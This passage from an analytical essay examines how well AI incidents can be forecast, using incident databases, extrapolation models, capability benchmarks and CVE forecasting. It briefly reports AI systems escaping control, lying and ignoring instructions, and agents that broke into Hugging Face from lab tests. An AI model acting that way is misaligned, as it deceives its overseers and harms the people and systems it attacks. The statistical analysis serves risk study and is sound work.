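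In *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), Trout, Koyejo and colleagues tried to measure incidents per unit of use. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks. Their incident index averages four series: entries on generative AI in the AIID, lawsuits, and disclosures by OpenAI and by Anthropic, such as the number of accounts Anthropic banned. Their usage index combines business spending with the numbers of users, messages and tokens. From 2023 to 2025 the incident index rose 3.8-fold and the usage index 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions that left out one or two of the series.

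Dividing incidents by exposure gives $r \times s$, so the 80% fall reflects both the incident rate and the share reported. If the share reported halved over those two years, the rate fell by only about 60%, and if it doubled, the rate fell by 90%. Some of the inputs are also doubtful measures of harm. Account bans, for example, rise when a company enforces its rules more strictly. Even so, the result counts against the simplest version of the third premise, in which incidents grow in line with use.

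Incident rates are easier to calculate for self-driving cars because California publishes the miles they drive. Abraham and colleagues found that the number of incidents reported in the media was flat from late 2020 to late 2024, while incidents per million miles declined, though the decline was not statistically significant ($p = 0.27$).

### Forecasts from past counts

The main attempt to forecast AI incidents came from a hackathon in 2025. The team took the yearly totals in the AIID and fitted a Poisson regression, a standard method for counts of independent events. In simplified form, the expected number of incidents $\lambda$ in year $t$ is

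$$\ln \lambda_t = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t - 2021)$$

In the model, incidents grow by a constant percentage each year, and that percentage changes once, in 2021. It gives recent years more weight, and a second model divides the total among seven types of risk.

The median forecast rises from 302 incidents in 2025 to 1,902 in 2030, with a 90% interval for 2030 of about 1,250 to 2,500. The team summarises this as a 6- to 11-fold rise in five years, which means growth of 43% to 62% a year. These multiples use a base of 215 incidents, which the study reports both as the total for 2024 and as its adjusted figure for 2025. The rise is 4- to 8-fold if the base is instead the study's median forecast for 2025.

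The team tested the model on three held-out years, each time fitting it only to earlier data. The last row of the table compares the median forecast for 2025 with the total that Stanford HAI later published.

| Year | Forecast | Recorded | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 91 | 98 | −7% |
| 2023 | 120 | 149 | −19% |
| 2024 | 204 | 215 | −5% |
| 2025 | 302 | 362 | −17% |

The model's average error in the three held-out years was 10.6%, compared with 14.3% for a simple baseline that scales up the average of the previous three years. The baseline was closer in 2022 and 2023, and the model had the lower average error only because of 2024. The model's forecast was too low in all four years.

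The intervals have been tested less thoroughly than the medians. The team adjusted the width of the intervals until they contained all three held-out results, so those results cannot confirm that the width is right. All the tests looked one year ahead, and errors usually grow over five years. The model is also built so that it cannot predict a fall in incidents.

The forecasts for types of risk look worse. The model's forecast for 2025 was 76 incidents of malicious use, down from 83 the year before. Voice&Data's *What ChatGPT’s presence in AI incident reports signals for safety* (2026) describes a Cybernews analysis that found 132 cases of fraud alone in the same database for 2025. The two classifications differ, but the forecast's category includes fraud, so the forecast was almost certainly far too low. The analysis was based on 346 incidents, the total for 2025 as of January 2026. That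 total, which forecasters were trying to predict, has since changed by 5%.

A change of method can make a forecast impossible to check. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, extrapolated the OECD monitor's monthly counts from January 2018 to October 2024 into three scenarios for 2030: fewer incidents than when they wrote, about 1,000 a month, and more than 2,500 a month. Monthly counts in their data peaked at 844 in early 2024. The OECD changed its software and its definition in November 2024, so the new counts are little help in judging which scenario is on course. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026) gives 435 for the start of 2026, about half the earlier peak, but incidents may not have fallen by that much.

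Both studies extrapolate from past incident counts and do not account for what AI models can do. No published study appears to have tested whether a measure of capability improves forecasts of AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as being at an early stage, although forecasting is established in other safety-critical fields.

The nearest thing to a capability-based forecast is a proposal in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026). It would predict "uplift", the extent to which a model helps people do something harmful, from the model's benchmark scores:

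$$U = \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \dots + \beta_n B_n$$

Experiments with human volunteers can take months, so researchers would estimate the weights $\beta$ from experiments on older models and then apply them to the scores $B$ of new ones. Such experiments are scarce. With ten experiments and ten benchmarks, the formula could fit the past results perfectly and still predict the next model's uplift badly. Uplift alone also doesn't produce an incident, because someone has to want to cause the harm and then succeed.

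### Two series that both rise

A researcher could easily find a strong correlation between capability and incidents. The ECI values here come from Epoch's September 2026 table.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents in the AIID | 149 | 233 | 362 |
| Best ECI score by the end of the year | 126.2 | 142.7 | 153.3 |
| US state AI laws (Stanford HAI) | 49 | 131 | 150 |

AI incidents have a correlation of 0.97 with the ECI and 0.89 with the number of state AI laws. Any two series that rise over the same years will correlate, even if they are unrelated, so neither correlation shows a causal link.

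The usual remedy is to compare changes instead of levels. The frontier gained 16.5 points in 2024 and 10.6 in 2025, a slowdown of about a third. The number of incidents rose by 84 and then by 129, so incident growth sped up while capability gains slowed, giving a correlation of −1. In percentage terms, incident growth fell from 56.4% to 55.4%, so both slowed, giving a correlation of +1. With only two changes in each series, the correlation has to be −1 or +1, and here the sign depends on whether incident growth is measured in counts or percentages.

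More years of data would help, but only slowly. With five yearly changes, a correlation must exceed 0.88 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. A more realistic correlation of 0.5 would be significant only with at least 16 yearly changes, and a series that starts in 2023 will not have that many until 2039.

Monthly data provide more points, but each one is noisier. If incidents are independent, a count of $N$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{N}$. For 233 incidents a year, that is about 15, and the difference between two such years has a standard deviation of about 22. A change of less than 42 incidents, or 18%, is therefore within the range that chance alone would usually produce. For two months with about 19 incidents each, that range extends to 63%.

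The 55% rise in 2025 is far too large to be noise of this kind. But testing whether incidents respond to pace requires detecting changes in growth, which depend on three annual counts instead of two. After 56% growth in 2024, growth in 2025 would have had to be above roughly 115% or below roughly 13% for the change to be distinguishable from chance.

The real noise is even larger because AI incidents are not independent. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so a single fault can cause many incidents at once. The AIID also relies on a few contributors, which adds to the noise. The hackathon team notes that one person compiled half of its reports.

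### A fair test

A better question than whether pace and incidents correlate is whether knowing the pace makes a forecast more accurate. One way to find out is to fit this formula twice, once as it stands and once with $d$ fixed at zero:

$$\ln N_{t+1} = a + b \ln N_t + c \ln E_t + d\,P_t$$

$P$ is a measure of pace, such as the frontier's gain over the previous six months. Researchers would fit the model with and without $P$ to data up to a given month, forecast incidents in the next period, add the observed figure to the data and repeat. If the version with $P$ makes clearly smaller forecast errors, pace has predictive value.

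The researchers would have to use every number as it stood on the date of the forecast, because Epoch and the AIID both revise their past figures. They would also have to choose the measure of pace, the delay and the type of incident in advance. Five measures, four delays and six types of incident make 120 combinations, and about six of them would pass a 5% significance test by chance. They could check the result by replacing $P$ with the number of state AI laws. If that improved the forecast just as much, pace would only be a proxy for the passage of time.

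If faster progress causes incidents only by attracting more users, $P$ adds nothing to a prediction that already includes exposure, $E$, even though pace matters. Researchers should run the test both without $E$, to see whether pace is a useful warning, and with $E$, to see whether capability changes the danger of each hour of use.

To help predict incidents, a measure of pace would have to improve on simple extrapolation, which has been surprisingly accurate. A forecaster who assumed that each year's percentage growth would repeat would have predicted 227 incidents for 2024 and 364 for 2025. The recorded totals were 233 and 362. No measure of pace could have improved much on those forecasts, and tying incident growth to the ECI's gain in the same year would have made the 2025 forecast worse. The accuracy of the extrapolation was partly luck, since chance alone would normally have produced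 larger errors.

### Cyber capability and cyber incidents in 2026

Yearly incident totals combine harms as different as robotaxi crashes and deepfake scams, so they may hide a link between measures of pace and one kind of harm. Cyberattacks are the best place to look for such a link because the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has repeatedly tested AI models' cyberattack skills in the same way.

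AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* applies the time-horizon method to tasks that require a model to find and exploit security weaknesses. It uses 80% horizons, with a fixed budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

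AISI's series has the same weakness as METR's at the top of its range. Only six tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

*The Watchtower Imperative* cites the security company CrowdStrike, which recorded an 89% yearly increase in real attacks by adversaries who use AI. AISI's two estimates of the horizon's doubling time are 8 months and 4.7 months, which imply that the horizon grows by a factor of 2.8 or 5.9 in a year. If attacks rose by a fixed percentage with each doubling of the horizon, that percentage would be 53% under the first estimate and 28% under the second. The CrowdStrike figure also rises whenever existing attackers start to use AI, even if they attack no more often than before.

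The Loss of Control Observatory's monthly count shows a much larger jump. The Observatory, which the UK government funds, collects reports of AI systems that escape their users' control, lie or ignore instructions. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) puts the July 2026 count at more than 300, almost twice as many as in June, and Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026) gives the exact numbers as 306 and 158.

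Even if AISI's horizon doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by only 16% a month, so steady growth in capability cannot explain the jump. Publicity may explain some of it, since agents attacked Hugging Face that month. June also seems to have been unusually quiet. Sina's headline total for 2026 is 1,664 reports. If that total runs to the end of July, the first five months would have averaged 240 reports, and July would be only 28% above that average.

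Several of the year's most serious incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, began in tests or training runs inside the laboratories. Exposure to such incidents depends on how many hours agents run in tests and how good the barriers around them are, and no public data series measures either. The models involved may also be unreleased, in which case an index of public models would change only after the incident and could not have warned of it.

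### Why severity is harder to predict than frequency

Forecasting the number of incidents does little to predict the harm they will do if a few extreme events cause most of it. Cebrian and colleagues model the damage from AI risks with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance that an event causes damage greater than $x$ is $(k/x)^\alpha$, where $k$ is the minimum damage. A smaller $\alpha$ makes extreme events more common. They use values of $\alpha$ from 3, for problems that ordinary users report, to 1.5, for those that experts report. They assumed these values for a simulation rather than estimating them from recorded damage. The last row adds a more extreme case.

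| $\alpha$ | Share of all damage from the worst 1% of events | Increase in the typical worst event if the number of events doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5% | 26% |
| 2 | 10% | 41% |
| 1.5 | 22% | 59% |
| 1.1 | 66% | 88% |

Past averages are a poor guide when $\alpha$ is low. Most short records contain none of the largest events, so their average is too low until one such event makes it jump. Halving the error in an average normally takes four times as much data, but at $\alpha = 1.5$ it takes eight times as much.

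As the last column shows, the worst incident tends to be more severe when there are more incidents, even if the typical incident has not changed. Trout and colleagues think, as others do, that the upper limit of severity is rising, from chatbots that invented refund policies in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. More capable and more trusted systems could be the reason, but so could a larger number of incidents. If that number rose 3.8-fold, as their index did between 2023 and 2025, the typical worst case at $\alpha = 1.5$ would be 2.4 times as severe. To show that incidents themselves have become more severe, an analyst would have to find that a growing share of them exceeds a fixed level of harm.

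Pace could still help to predict severe events by predicting the total number of incidents. Suppose there are 1,000 incidents a year and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is then about 10%, and with 2,000 incidents it is about 18%. But nobody knows the real chance that an incident becomes a catastrophe. If no catastrophe happens in $T$ years, the data are still consistent, at the usual 95% level, with a rate of up to $3/T$ a year. Three years without a catastrophe therefore cannot rule out a rate of one a year, even if AI systems had stayed the same throughout.

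### What a capability threshold can warn of

Capability tests are most valuable where no incidents have been recorded, because they can show that an attack has become possible before anyone carries it out. A forecast from past counts cannot predict the first event of its kind, since there are no earlier events to extrapolate from. If no model can break into a network without human help, the rate of such attacks is zero however widely people use AI. Once a model can, the rate is above zero, though it may still be tiny.

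AISI's results from spring 2026 include tests on two simulated networks, in which a model must plan and carry out a long attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first, a 32-step attack on a corporate network, in 6 of 10 attempts, and the second, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. Within months, agents had broken into Hugging Face. AISI's results did not indicate the target or the date, but they gave good reason to tighten the barriers around agents in testing.

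For many decisions, it is enough to know which kinds of incident to expect. A security team, for example, needs to know which attacks to defend against more than how many will occur next year. Trout and colleagues similarly argue that records of past losses go out of date too quickly to set insurance prices. They recommend that insurers test the AI systems themselves, much as they already rely on simulated break-ins when they insure against cyberattacks. If time horizons double every four months, a loss from three years ago involved a model whose time horizon was about 1/500 of today's.

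However, a threshold gives neither a probability nor a date. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, and the model began with access to them. AISI states that its results do not show how well models would do against defended systems. The track record is also very short, with one warning that came before one serious attack. Judging how well thresholds work as warnings would require listing every threshold that models have crossed and counting how many were not followed by a serious incident within, say, a year.

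Deepfakes are a second, equally uncertain case. After adjusting for media attention and the availability of tools, Abraham and colleagues found that the risk from deepfakes shifted upwards in March 2022, while recorded incidents did not surge until 2023. They connect the shift with better software for making deepfakes. A warning of about a year would have been useful, but they dated the shift using the whole series, including later data that a forecaster in 2022 would not have had.

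### Lessons from counting software flaws

Security researchers have far more experience of this kind of forecasting. A public catalogue called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) records software flaws and now gains more than 40,000 entries a year. At that volume, chance alone changes the yearly count by only about 1%, compared with 18% for the AIID.

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a non-profit, forecasts the number of software vulnerabilities (CVEs) published each year. Its forecast for 2025 was off by 7.5%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FIRST Forecasts Record-Breaking 50,000+ CVEs in 2026* (2026). Its forecast for 2024 was more than 6,000 too low, according to DIGIT. For 2026, Infosecurity Magazine gives a median forecast of 59,427 and a 90% interval from 30,012 to 117,673, which is wide enough to include either a sharp fall or a doubling, even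 though FIRST had decades of data.

Gamblin (2026) calculated in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* that the count was already 46% above the forecast by the end of April. He attributes almost all of the excess to two organisations that had greatly increased the number of flaws they publish, not to less secure software. His revised total for the year is 65,632. However, he gives the original forecast as 43,757, well below the median reported in Infosecurity Magazine. The revised total is only 10% above that median and well inside the interval.

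AI is one reason the number of entries has grown. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) describes AI tools that help developers find and fix hundreds of flaws in a single release, but it also mentions old backlogs and projects that had received little scrutiny. A measure of AI's pace might have improved the forecast for 2026, because more capable models find more flaws. But the forecast would have been misleading as a prediction of danger, since it is usually good news when developers find and fix flaws in their own software.

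FIRST's researchers distinguish all new flaws, which they compare to heavy rain, from those that attackers exploit or probably soon will, which they compare to the water that could flood a house. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* reports that the work of repairing the dangerous flaws has stayed flat and that their share of all flaws has held steady. Both claims cannot be quite right, because a steady share of a fast-growing total is a growing number. The distinction is still useful, and forecasters could apply it to AI by testing whether pace predicts the number of incidents above a fixed level of harm, which MIT's tracker already lets users count.
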